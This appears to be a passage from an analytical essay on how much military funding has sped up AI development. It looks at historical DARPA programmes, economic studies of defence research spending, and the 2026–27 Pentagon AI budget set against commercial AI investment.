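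This early money may have done little to bring AGI closer. It created a profession, and some of its members or their students did important work decades later. But the laboratories mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, while today's AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples. The Navy did support an early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s, but neural networks did not succeed until computers were many orders of magnitude faster. If AI research had started five years later, it might have caught up before those computers arrived and lost very little time.

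### Strategic Computing

In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, its most direct attempt to speed up AI. Over ten years it spent about $1 billion on chips, computer designs and AI software. Japan had recently announced its own plan for intelligent computers, which helped DARPA persuade Congress to fund the initiative.

DARPA gave the programme a practical goal for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. DARPA hoped that these projects would create demand for better AI, which would in turn create demand for better computers.

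In 1985 the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box full of computers, drove about a kilometre of test road near Denver at walking pace. Two years later it could reach about 20 km/h in good conditions, but shadows and changes in the light still caused it to make errors. The pilot's assistant was a group of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. It was meant to monitor the aircraft, assess threats and suggest tactics. It ran in simulators, but no fighter squadron received it.

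DARPA began cutting back the AI work in 1987, when Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who thought the field had promised too much, took over its computing office. The agency soon gave up on the vehicle and put more of its money into computers that run many calculations at once. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the standard history of the programme, conclude that it had technical successes but never achieved machine intelligence.

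Some benefits came later. A planning program with roots in this research helped to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA claimed that, by its own accounting, the savings repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. Strategic Computing also funded Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vans, and in 1995 a successor steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States while its passengers worked the accelerator and brakes.

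A German project gives some idea of what might have happened without the programme. In 1987 a van developed by Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich drove itself at 96 km/h on an empty motorway. A motorway is easier than a winding test road, and the project was not purely civilian, because Dickmanns worked at a university run by the German armed forces. But his team was much smaller than the American one, so more money was probably not what the American vehicle needed most.

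### A target and a prize

Congress tried another approach in the defence authorisation act it passed in October 2000. The act set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Remote-controlled vehicles would count, so the goal did not require vehicles that could drive themselves.

By 2015 the Army had no operational fleet of unmanned combat vehicles. It had planned several such vehicles for Future Combat Systems, a modernisation programme on which it spent more than $18 billion, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 and the last of its large robots was cancelled soon after. In 2007 the Army had sent three small armed robots to Iraq, where they apparently never fired a shot. Soldiers did use several thousand small remote-controlled robots, mainly to inspect and disarm bombs. Those robots already worked, and soldiers urgently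 needed them to deal with bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The law set a goal but did not commit anyone to buy anything. A company that developed an unmanned tank in 2005 would have had one possible customer and no assurance of an order. There is little evidence that the goal alone made self-driving technology arrive sooner, though DARPA cited it as a reason for its next attempt.

On 13 March 2004, DARPA held a race for self-driving vehicles along a route of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert, offering $1 million to the team that finished fastest. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race, over 132 miles, on 8 October 2005. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford's entry, a modified Volkswagen called Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

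DARPA paid a prize only for success, so universities, companies and hobbyists put in much of the money and labour, an example of public funding drawing in private investment ("crowding in"). One competitor, David Hall, who owned a loudspeaker company, developed a spinning laser sensor for his own vehicle. He then sold improved versions to other teams for a third DARPA race, held on mock city streets in 2007.

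Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired engineers from other entries. The races almost certainly made that project start sooner, since they brought its future staff together and showed that the task was possible. Yet the public could not take rides without a driver behind the wheel until 2020, when Google's successor company, Waymo, opened such a service in Phoenix. The intervening years went mostly on making the cars safe in traffic and in rare situations that a desert race did not test. An industry that started three years sooner may therefore have reached the public less than three years sooner. (DARPA's later robotics challenge, which grew out of the Fukushima nuclear accident, belongs with the effects of disasters.)

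### An assistant for officers

CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was a DARPA programme to develop software that could learn from experience and help an officer with email, meetings and schedules. The research institute SRI International led it from 2003 to 2008, with about 300 researchers at more than twenty institutions and a budget of roughly $150 million. The Army adopted some of CALO's learning software for a system that commanders used to share maps and plans.

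Siri grew out of CALO. Adam Cheyer, one of CALO's lead engineers, co-founded a company called Siri in 2007 with private investment. The company released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and made Siri part of the iPhone in October 2011. Siri came into wide use eight years after CALO began.

Much of that delay came from Siri's need for fast mobile internet, a popular smartphone and good speech recognition, not from military research. The iPhone only appeared in 2007. Google released a phone app for searching by voice in 2008, so something like Siri was probably coming anyway, and CALO might have brought it forward by a year or two. CALO did less for AI in general. Early versions of Siri could book a table or set an alarm but not hold much of a conversation. Today's assistants can, but they rely on large language models, which came mainly from commercial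 laboratories a decade later.

### Why the results differed

The table compares the cases on three conditions. The estimated effects on timing are rough judgements, because nobody can observe how computing would have developed without Pentagon funding.

| Case | Was the military the main buyer? | Did the technology already work? | Did the design suit civilians? | Probable effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
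| Chips, 1962–68 | Yes, together with NASA | Yes, but it was expensive | Yes | One to four years sooner |
| VHSIC | No | Yes | Partly | Up to about a year sooner |
| SAGE | Yes | As a prototype | In part | Real-time systems perhaps several years sooner |
| ARPA's AI laboratories | Yes, of AI research | No | Too early to tell | A field formed sooner; effect on AGI unknown |
| Strategic Computing | Largely, of AI research | No | In part | Little visible effect on general AI |
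| One-third goal | Yes, but without firm orders | Only by remote control | No | None visible |
| Grand Challenges | No | Nearly | Yes | Perhaps a few years sooner for the industry's start |
| CALO | No | In part | Yes | Perhaps a year or two sooner for phone assistants |

Comparing the chips of the 1960s with VHSIC isolates the effect of market share fairly well, because the customer and the kind of product were the same. In the 1960s, when the government bought nearly every chip, its orders moved the whole industry along the learning curve. By the time of VHSIC, it bought about an eighth of all semiconductors, and companies made similar progress with money from other sources.

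The two attempts at a self-driving vehicle show how much depends on whether a technology is ready. Strategic Computing spent many millions on its vehicle, while the prizes for the two desert races would have totalled $3 million even if DARPA had paid both. Stanley succeeded mainly because it came later. Between 1987 and 2005, computers became roughly a thousand times more powerful for the same price, and satellite positioning and laser sensors improved enormously. Armed forces can make a working device cheaper by buying thousands more of it, but their funding is much less dependable when nobody knows how to make the device work.

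Even when the military is the main buyer, its orders also do little for civilian technology if nobody else wants the product. Missile engineers needed small, reliable chips, and computer manufacturers wanted much the same thing. Remote-controlled tanks have no obvious civilian equivalent, so even a large order for them would have done little to improve delivery vans.

Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. For example, an armed force is more likely to place large orders for something that already works, so its orders may appear to have caused progress that would have happened anyway.

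### How famous successes distort the record

People who list military contributions to computing usually start with technologies that everyone uses and then look for a defence contract in their history. This makes defence funding look more effective than it was. If the Pentagon backed twenty projects, and two led to famous products while the other eighteen came to nothing, the success rate would be 10%, but it would look like 100% fifty years later if people remembered only those two.

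Tracing a 1950s computer back to a military contract also provides only weak evidence that the contract made a difference. If the government paid for three-quarters of the computer field in that decade, about three-quarters of the successes would have had government money behind them even if that money worked no better than private money. The evidence is stronger if the project was about to lose its other funding, as Whirlwind was.

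Famous failures distort the record too. Strategic Computing attracts attention because its goals were so ambitious, and a critic could choose it as selectively as an enthusiast chooses Minuteman. Some successful programmes may also still be secret.

A fairer method is to choose the programmes before looking at how they turned out. The five military efforts to shrink electronics in the 1950s come close to such a sample. They were Tinkertoy, Micromodule, molecular electronics, and separate Army and Navy projects on thin-film circuits. None of them produced the chip. Slomovic argues that they still helped, because trying several approaches improved the odds that one would work, and because companies could see from their variety how much the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. Texas Instruments did respond to that interest. But the armed forces contributed most by buying chips in quantity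 after Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented them, and a sample of these five projects leaves that out.

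## What do economists find when defence research spending rises?

Some economists avoid the problem of choosing cases by studying what happened after a country's total defence research spending rose or fell. They find that when spending rises, companies soon do more research of their own. It is much less clear whether the economy is more productive fifteen years later.

### Private research rises too

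Comparing industries that get a lot of military research money with industries that get little would be a misleading way to measure how that money affects private research. If electronics is booming, companies expand their laboratories, and a defence ministry that wants to benefit from the boom gives them contracts. Public and private research then rise together although neither caused the other. If a government instead funds research to rescue a shrinking industry, public funding rises while private research falls, and the funding can wrongly appear to have caused the fall.

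*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses an instrument, meaning a source of changes in government research money that is unrelated to how an industry is doing. National defence research budgets change because of wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and some industries always depend on those budgets far more than others. Suppose aerospace normally gets 40% of a country's defence research money and textiles get 1%. If the budget grows by $10 billion after an attack, the predicted increase is $4 billion for aerospace and $100 million for textiles. The actual increases may differ because officials also respond to events in each industry. The economists therefore use only the changes in public money that the prediction accounts for, and check whether private research grew more in industries with larger predicted increases.

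They applied this method to industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to individual French companies. The OECD analysis accounts for worldwide booms in an industry and for permanent differences, such as one country's carmakers always doing more research than another's. The French analysis compares each company with itself in other years.

Both sets of data show crowding in, meaning that companies spend more of their own money on research when government funding rises. On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research raises company-funded research by 5 to 6%. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen estimated 4.3% in a 2019 version of the paper, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

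The dollar value of such a percentage depends on how much each side was already spending. The 2019 version gives the example of American aerospace, which received about $3.03 billion of defence research money in 2002. The economists estimated that this led companies to spend another $1.63 billion of their own, or 54 cents for each public dollar.

Economists suggest several reasons why companies would spend more. A contract may pay for a laboratory that the company can also use for civilian work, making some previously unprofitable private projects profitable. Companies may learn from one another's government-funded work. Or a company may already have had good projects but been unable to borrow enough for them, like the laboratory that was $200 million short in January.

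The effect is smaller in American data. *Does mission-oriented funding stimulate private R&D?* compares the fifty states and the District of Columbia between 1968 and 2017, using the fact that a change in the national military research budget affects some states much more than others. Over four or five years, a 10% increase in defence research in a state raised privately funded research there by 1.1 to 1.4%.

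Part of the gap arises because Moretti and his colleagues' 10% is an increase in all government-funded research, whereas the state figure is for defence research alone. If defence makes up about half of the government's total, 10% more defence research is only 5% more government research, and the OECD result would then imply a private increase of 2.5 to 3%, still about twice the state figure. The state figure probably also leaves out some private research prompted in other states, for example when a contractor in Texas gives a Californian supplier a reason to do more research.

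Moretti and colleagues find that when a government pays for more research in one industry, companies in the same industry abroad also do more. American funding for chemical research, for instance, would raise private research in the German chemical industry as well. This might disappoint a ministry that wanted a lead over other countries, but it increases the effect of the spending on how soon a technology is developed anywhere in the world.

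### More researchers or better-paid ones?

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that much of any increase in American federal research money goes into higher pay for scientists rather than more research, because a country cannot produce many more scientists at short notice.

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to spend on researchers and employs 200 of them at $500,000 each. Its budget and those of all its competitors then grow by 10%, and competition for researchers raises pay by 6%. The laboratory can now employ 207 people, an increase of 3.5%. A company with no government contract also has to pay the higher salaries, so it must find more money or let some researchers go.

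In the 2019 version of their paper, Moretti and colleagues found that the number of research staff rose in both the OECD and the French data, while wages rose only a little. The study of American states also found more jobs for engineers. A 10% increase in defence research brought roughly 0.5 to 1% more jobs in the occupations and industries where the study found an effect.

Goolsbee could still be right about a whole country. An aircraft manufacturer can hire engineers from car companies without raising pay much, but the car companies then have fewer engineers. A comparison between the two industries may then exaggerate the benefit, because the gain in aircraft and the loss in cars both widen the gap. The economists' wage figures are good evidence that one industry can expand quickly, but weaker evidence that a country can expand all its research at once.

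### Productivity fifteen years later

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023; last revised December 2025) examines how government research affects the American economy as a whole. It uses the sums Congress approved for research between 1947 and 2019 at five agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Together these agencies usually account for about 90% of federal research spending. The paper uses approvals instead of payments because companies often know about a payment years before it arrives.

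The economists counted a funding change as significant if it was a rise of at least 5% or a cut of at least 2.5% after inflation, and found 257. They read budgets, committee reports, presidential speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. In 46 cases the reason was the short-term state of the economy. In 2009, for example, Congress gave the National Institutes of Health extra money as part of a stimulus package. The economists left these cases out of their main analysis because a recession might itself affect later productivity. Most of the others had longer-term aims, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or reducing deaths from cancer.

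They then followed total factor productivity, which is how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital, for fifteen years after each change. When Congress approved more money for non-defence research, productivity barely changed for several years, then rose slowly. After fifteen years, it was about 0.2% higher for every 1% that the new money had added to the government's research capital, the accumulated value of its past research.

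Some of that rise came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built over the same years. Excluding that contribution, the effect is about 0.11%. The government's research capital is worth around 6% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs 0.06% of GDP and raises yearly output by 0.11%. Each extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.83 to output every year, a return of 183%. Depending on the method, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140 to 210%, before subtracting about 16 percentage points for the value research loses as it ages.

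These returns are very high, and they depend partly on the space race. When the economists leave out the late 1950s and early 1960s, the statistical evidence becomes much weaker. Leaving out only NASA's budget has little effect on the main estimate but makes it less precise.

The defence results are inconclusive. Productivity was higher between about two and eight years after an increase in defence research, then fell, though the fall could easily be due to chance. Estimates of the effect of adding 1% to the government's research capital through defence alone range from a 0.13% fall in productivity to a 0.20% rise, none of them statistically significant. One estimate that separates defence from other research is close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22% to 0.39%. That interval includes zero, negative effects and the 0.11% estimated for non-defence research, so defence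 research could be as productive as other research, have no effect, or reduce productivity.

Congress usually approves weapons purchases in the same bills as defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that the stock of military equipment grows by up to $1.88 for each extra dollar of defence research capital. The early rise may therefore be partly due to factories filling large orders. This matters for forecasting AI because forecasters care more about the next eight years than the next fifteen.

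They offer three possible explanations for the lack of a clear long-term benefit:

- **Secrecy.** Much military research is classified, whereas NASA and the National Institutes of Health have offices whose job is to pass results on.
- **Development.** Most defence money pays for designing and improving particular products, not for discovering things that other people could use. At the peak of a defence increase, up to 66 cents of each extra dollar goes to development. At the peak of a non-defence increase, up to 32 cents goes to basic research.
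- **Delay.** Military research may take more than fifteen years to benefit civilians, in which case the study would miss most of the benefit.

The explanation about development has good support from other research. According to the study of American states, development accounted for about 90% of military research funding in 2015. The explanation about secrecy is harder to test because secret programmes also tend to be development programmes. As for delay, a benefit that takes twenty years to appear could matter a lot to the economy but still come too late to affect whether AGI arrives in the 2030s.

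It is also hard to isolate the effects of defence research, because events that frighten Congress into paying for military research also lead it to pay for civilian research, as when the launch of Sputnik led to the creation of NASA. After a defence increase, non-defence research capital grows by up to 93 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to separate the effects of the two, but having only one country's history limits how well they can do so.

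### How both results can be right

One study finds that defence research stimulates private research and productivity, while the other does not find a lasting benefit. Most of this apparent disagreement arises because the studies measure different things at different times.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also find crowding in. About five years after a defence increase, private research capital is up by as much as 85 cents for each extra dollar of defence research capital. After a non-defence increase, it rises by at most 20 cents. But the effect of the defence increase later reverses, and private research capital ends up as much as 88 cents lower than it would have been. Moretti and his colleagues relate private research to the previous year's government funding, so their method is good at detecting the early rise but would probably miss a fall ten years later.

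Nobody has shown why the fall happens. Defence research spending itself tends to drop back after about a decade, so companies that expanded to win military work may shrink again when there is less of it. The fall might also be partly a statistical accident, since estimates so far ahead are less reliable.

More private research also doesn't necessarily make the economy more productive. If a company spends $50 million of its own money to improve its chances of winning a fighter contract, that counts as crowding in. The country may get a better fighter, but supermarkets and hospitals will be no more productive than before.

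The productivity gains that Moretti and his colleagues report are small. In the 2019 version, they estimated that if defence research in an industry rose by one percentage point of the industry's value added, its productivity would grow by, say, 2.1% a year instead of 2%. American defence research grew by 52% between 2001 and 2004, after the 11 September attacks. They calculated that this raised yearly productivity growth by 0.006 of a percentage point, ignoring the effect of the taxes needed to pay for it.

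If growth had stayed that much higher for fifteen years, productivity would have ended up less than 0.1% higher. This would be almost impossible to detect in national figures, especially with margins of error as wide as Fieldhouse and Mertens'. Their inconclusive result is therefore what we should expect if Moretti and his colleagues are right, but we might also see it if defence research had no lasting effect.

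### Wartime orders and open contracts

Fieldhouse and Mertens use data that begin after the Second World War, during which the United States made its largest military research effort up to that time. They accept that wartime research may explain some of the fast productivity growth of the 1950s, and cite Gross and Sampat (2023) on the lasting effects of that research.

Gross and Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency that paid companies and universities to work on radar, medicines and other urgent problems. They found that its contracts changed what Americans patented after the war and helped some places grow into centres of technology. This is evidence that a brief period of military spending can have effects decades later. The effect on total invention is less clear, because a growing centre may attract inventors who would otherwise have worked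 elsewhere.

Large orders can raise productivity even without research money. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) uses archive records to study American aircraft plants during the Second World War. When the armed forces ordered more aircraft, plants made more with the workers and machines they had, and those already close to full capacity improved most. They changed their production methods, passed work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. The aircraft, like the chips of the 1960s, already worked before the large orders came.

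The results also depend on how a ministry writes its contracts. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of competition that a US Air Force programme for small companies ran at the same time. The Air Force specified what it wanted in conventional competitions and let companies propose their own ideas in open ones. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to see the armed forces adopt its technology. Winning a conventional one had neither effect, but made the company more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

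This fits the suspicion that much defence research does little for civilians because it is too specific. It also means a ministry could change the result without spending more. For example, a contract for a model that reads the ministry's radar data might cost the same as a contract for anything that makes models better at reading unfamiliar data, but the two might affect general AI very differently.

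### Which findings apply to frontier AI?

All of these studies cover settings where the state paid for a large part of the research. In the years Fieldhouse and Mertens cover, American governments' research capital averaged 6.6% of GDP (2.7% for defence and 3.9% for everything else), slightly more than businesses' 6.3%. By contrast, private companies pay for nearly all research at the frontier of AI.

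This makes the best-known estimate, that private research rises by 5 to 6% when government research rises by 10%, risky to reuse. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion a year on research and companies spend $100 billion, a 10% rise in government spending would be $100 million. Using the lower figure, private research would rise by 5%, or $5 billion, which is $50 for every extra public dollar. In American aerospace, the 2019 estimate was 54 cents for every public dollar. At that rate, the extra $100 million would add $54 million of private research, about 0.05% of what companies were already spending.

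The two answers differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. The answer based on dollars is easier to believe, because the economists' reasons for crowding in depend on what a contract pays for, and $100 million cannot pay for much of a $100 billion effort. Even 54 cents may be too high for a leading AI company, because it can usually raise money for a promising project without help. A small AI company is more like the firms in Howell's study, and a military contract might make a real difference to its survival.

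Goolsbee's argument probably applies more strongly to AI than to research in general, because few people have trained the largest models and it takes years to teach others how. It also extends to advanced chips, since a ministry's orders may only raise their price until manufacturers can expand production.

The delays are also long by the standards of AI forecasts. In Fieldhouse and Mertens' data, the government's research capital peaks eight to ten years after Congress approves the money, and the number of new science and engineering doctorates starts to rise noticeably only after seven or eight years. Such effects should therefore carry very little weight for someone who expects AGI within five years. AI might respond faster because renting computing power takes less time than training a physicist, but none of these studies covers a field in which progress depends so heavily on buying computing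 power.

Secrecy and narrow specifications can limit how much a military programme benefits everyone else. This finding is the most likely to carry over, because the reasons for it do not depend on how much of the research the state pays for.

The studies measure research spending, jobs, patents and productivity. None estimates when a technology arrived, or when it would have arrived with less defence money. The measures can change without any technology arriving sooner or later. For example, companies might spend 5% more on research and use all the extra money to make existing products slightly better. Defence money could also help one laboratory overcome an obstacle a year early, and the effect might not appear in national productivity figures for a decade.

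## How large is military demand for AI beside commercial demand today?

Military demand for AI is growing fast, but it is still small beside commercial demand. In 2026 four American companies planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-lived equipment. The Pentagon asked Congress for $46 billion to spend on AI computing over several years, but Congress had not approved the request by early December.

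Reports about military AI often mix up what the Pentagon has requested, what Congress has approved and what the Pentagon has spent. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and helps the armed forces buy them, received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it, more than 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Suppliers might expand before Congress decides if they expect it to approve the request, but they have little reason to if it is likely to refuse.

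### What the Pentagon asked for

The Trump administration requested about $1.5 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. About $1.45 trillion was for the Pentagon, and most of the rest was for nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. The Pentagon's share included $350 billion that depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. The remainder of the Pentagon's share would come from the annual spending bills, which usually need 60 Senate votes.

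Most of the money that newspapers reported as AI spending was in the reconciliation request. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". That includes $53.6 billion for drones, $46 billion for AI infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a classified programme called AI-enabled deterrence, and $0.5 billion for projects to automate work such as intelligence reporting and maintenance.

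The $53.6 billion for drones has five parts:

| Part | $ billion | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 16.9 | Unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
| Counter-drone defences | 14.4 | Protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets unmanned systems work together |
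| Force generation | 4.3 | Staff, training, exercises and upkeep |

Only collaborative autonomy, about 8% of the total, is mainly for software.

The $46 billion total for AI computing includes two figures that people also quote separately, $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal and $4.2 billion for equipment at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks. The remaining $12.3 billion is for that agency's operations. Adding either of the separately quoted figures to the $46 billion would count the same money twice.

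The AI Arsenal would build data centres secure enough for classified work and fill them with advanced chips. The 2027 request contains the whole $46 billion plan, so the Arsenal's $29.5 billion is not a first instalment of it. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the $46 billion as a "multi-year" investment, which probably means that the Pentagon would receive the money at once and spend it over several years.

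The Pentagon has not planned much regular funding to follow it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) lists about $1.2 billion of regular funding for 2028 to 2031 in the account that would hold the AI Arsenal, and that has to cover all of the account's programmes. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so keeping the new data centres competitive would require another large funding approval.

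On 14 October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the Pentagon wanted about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. He was probably rounding the $53.6 billion requested for drones, so adding the two would probably count the same money twice. Military Times called the $50 billion separate from the drone money, while MeriTalk (2026) called it part of the $350 billion reconciliation request. *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (Defense Daily, 2026) quotes him as saying that the money was in the reconciliation bill and would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, among others. The $53.6 billion was also in that bill and meant for the same group. Everything else listed under technology and autonomy comes to $48.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, which leaves no obvious room for a second $50 billion.

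### What Congress has done

In mid-October, the government was running on temporary funding, and Congress had passed neither the reconciliation bill nor final spending bills for 2027. The House had adopted a much smaller plan by two votes. It included $60 billion for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. The Senate had not voted on a plan.

Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the $350 billion bill before the new Congress met in January, but the biggest obstacles had come from his own party (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). A week later *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had said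 a bill of that size was "not going to happen".

In early December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for the following year. He still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expected a final total closer to $1 trillion.

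Some of the reconciliation request may survive in the annual bills. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion that includes almost $69 billion the administration had wanted through reconciliation. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That would greatly increase the group's budget but is less than 6% of what the Pentagon wanted for it.

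The AI data centres seem to have done worse, since MeriTalk's account of the Senate bill mentions no money for them. It does mention additions totalling about $68 billion for munitions, missile defence, drones and two space programmes. If those additions make up most of the $69 billion, hardly any is left for AI computing.

The bill was not yet law in early December, and the temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. Temporary funding usually continues the previous year's programmes without allowing new ones, so the AI Arsenal could not normally start under another extension. Pentagon officials have said some of their priorities may have to wait until fiscal 2028.

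The armed forces have some approved money for AI. Congress provided roughly $150 billion for defence through reconciliation in the 2026 budget cycle. Hegseth said only $1.2 billion of it was for autonomous systems, though the annual budget pays for other such systems. Still, forecasters who treat the 2027 request as money already going to AI developers will greatly overestimate defence demand.

### What the money would buy

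Even if Congress had approved the full request, most of the money would have gone to military equipment and software for particular military tasks. The table adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists separately from the $53.6 billion. The entries in the table's last column are judgements.

| Type of spending | Requested ($ billion) | Likely help to general AI |
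|---|---|---|
| Computing | 46.0 | Some, if the Pentagon uses it to train large models |
| Using existing models for office, cyber and intelligence work | 0.5 | Little, apart from income for the suppliers |
| Software for particular military tasks | 4.5 | Little, unless the methods also work elsewhere |
| Drones, counter-drone defences, logistics and staff | 69.7 | Almost none |
| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Unknown |

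Task software and physical systems together make up about 60% of the $123 billion. Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of the Pentagon's comptroller, said the drone and counter-drone money was "all going into existing systems and technologies". If he is right, that money would mainly get drones to soldiers sooner.

Most of the computing money would probably go on using AI too. The plan includes a central site for training models, regional centres near military headquarters, and computers in containers for use in the field. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* said the infrastructure would support the growth and deployment of AI across the federal government. Commercial models can work on classified data only if they run on classified computers, which the plan would supply. An analyst might then be able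 to search ten years of secret reports in an afternoon, using a model no more capable than one the public already uses.

The Pentagon put the whole $53.6 billion for drones in a research and development account, although most of it would pay for equipment, logistics and training. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended this by saying that drones change within weeks, so the armed forces would not be buying one fixed design in bulk. He may be right about drones, but this accounting would make American defence research appear to grow by tens of billions of dollars. Applying economists' estimates of how much private research follows public research to that increase would greatly overstate the private research that would follow.

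The Army's science and technology budget, which covers the early-stage research most likely to be useful to civilians, would fall from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, according to MeriTalk.

Some money outside the AI budget could do more for general AI. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that build industrial capacity, and a 2025 law lets it lend up to $200 billion. The reconciliation request included $20 billion to cover the cost of such loans. A loan to a company that makes chip components or electrical equipment might relieve a shortage that was delaying every AI laboratory. It is unclear from the request how much, if any, would go to such companies, and some of them could have borrowed from a bank instead.

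### Four companies and one ministry

After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). By July 2026, Amazon had raised its plan to $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026).

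The four companies planned to spend $315 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase almost seven times the Pentagon's entire $46 billion computing request. If the Pentagon received that money and spent it evenly over four years, it would spend $11.5 billion a year, or 1.6% of what the companies planned for 2026.

The comparison is rough because the $725 billion also pays for Amazon's warehouses and for computers not used for AI, and it leaves out other companies that build AI data centres. Even if only half of it were for AI, the Pentagon's share would be about 3%.

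Military spending on AI before the 2027 request was smaller still. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI accounted for roughly 1% of the department's budget. That would be less than $10 billion, or about a fortieth of what the four companies spent on equipment that year. He thinks the United States and China are competing to adopt AI well, and are not in an arms race over AI spending.

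### How much do the laboratories earn from defence?

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. According to its notice of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the maximum, for work due to finish by July 2026.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within a year, it would have provided 1% of that. Axios, citing unnamed sources, later put the figure at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026), which OpenAI has not confirmed. If that is right, $200 million would be about 0.3% of OpenAI's annualised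 revenue.

The share is similar for Anthropic, though its revenue run rate of more than $65 billion is also unconfirmed, because Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single source. The contract is worth less than 0.1% of Google's revenue, which was already about $350 billion in 2024. It could have mattered more to xAI, whose AI products were earning far less when it won the contract.

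These contracts do not include everything the laboratories earn from defence. Armed forces also buy the laboratories' models through other companies, such as Palantir and Amazon, and some contracts may be secret. But even if OpenAI or Anthropic earned $1 billion a year from defence, five times the published maximum, that would be about 1.5% of its reported revenue.

Anthropic's recent history also suggests that a leading laboratory can grow without the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. If the Reuters figure is roughly right, the company's annualised revenue still passed $65 billion by the end of July. Revenue might have grown slightly faster with the Pentagon's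 business, but private customers clearly provided nearly all of the growth.

### China and France

Figures for China are much less reliable. Its government announced a defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) for 2025, but does not publish a figure for military AI. The best-known outside estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment.

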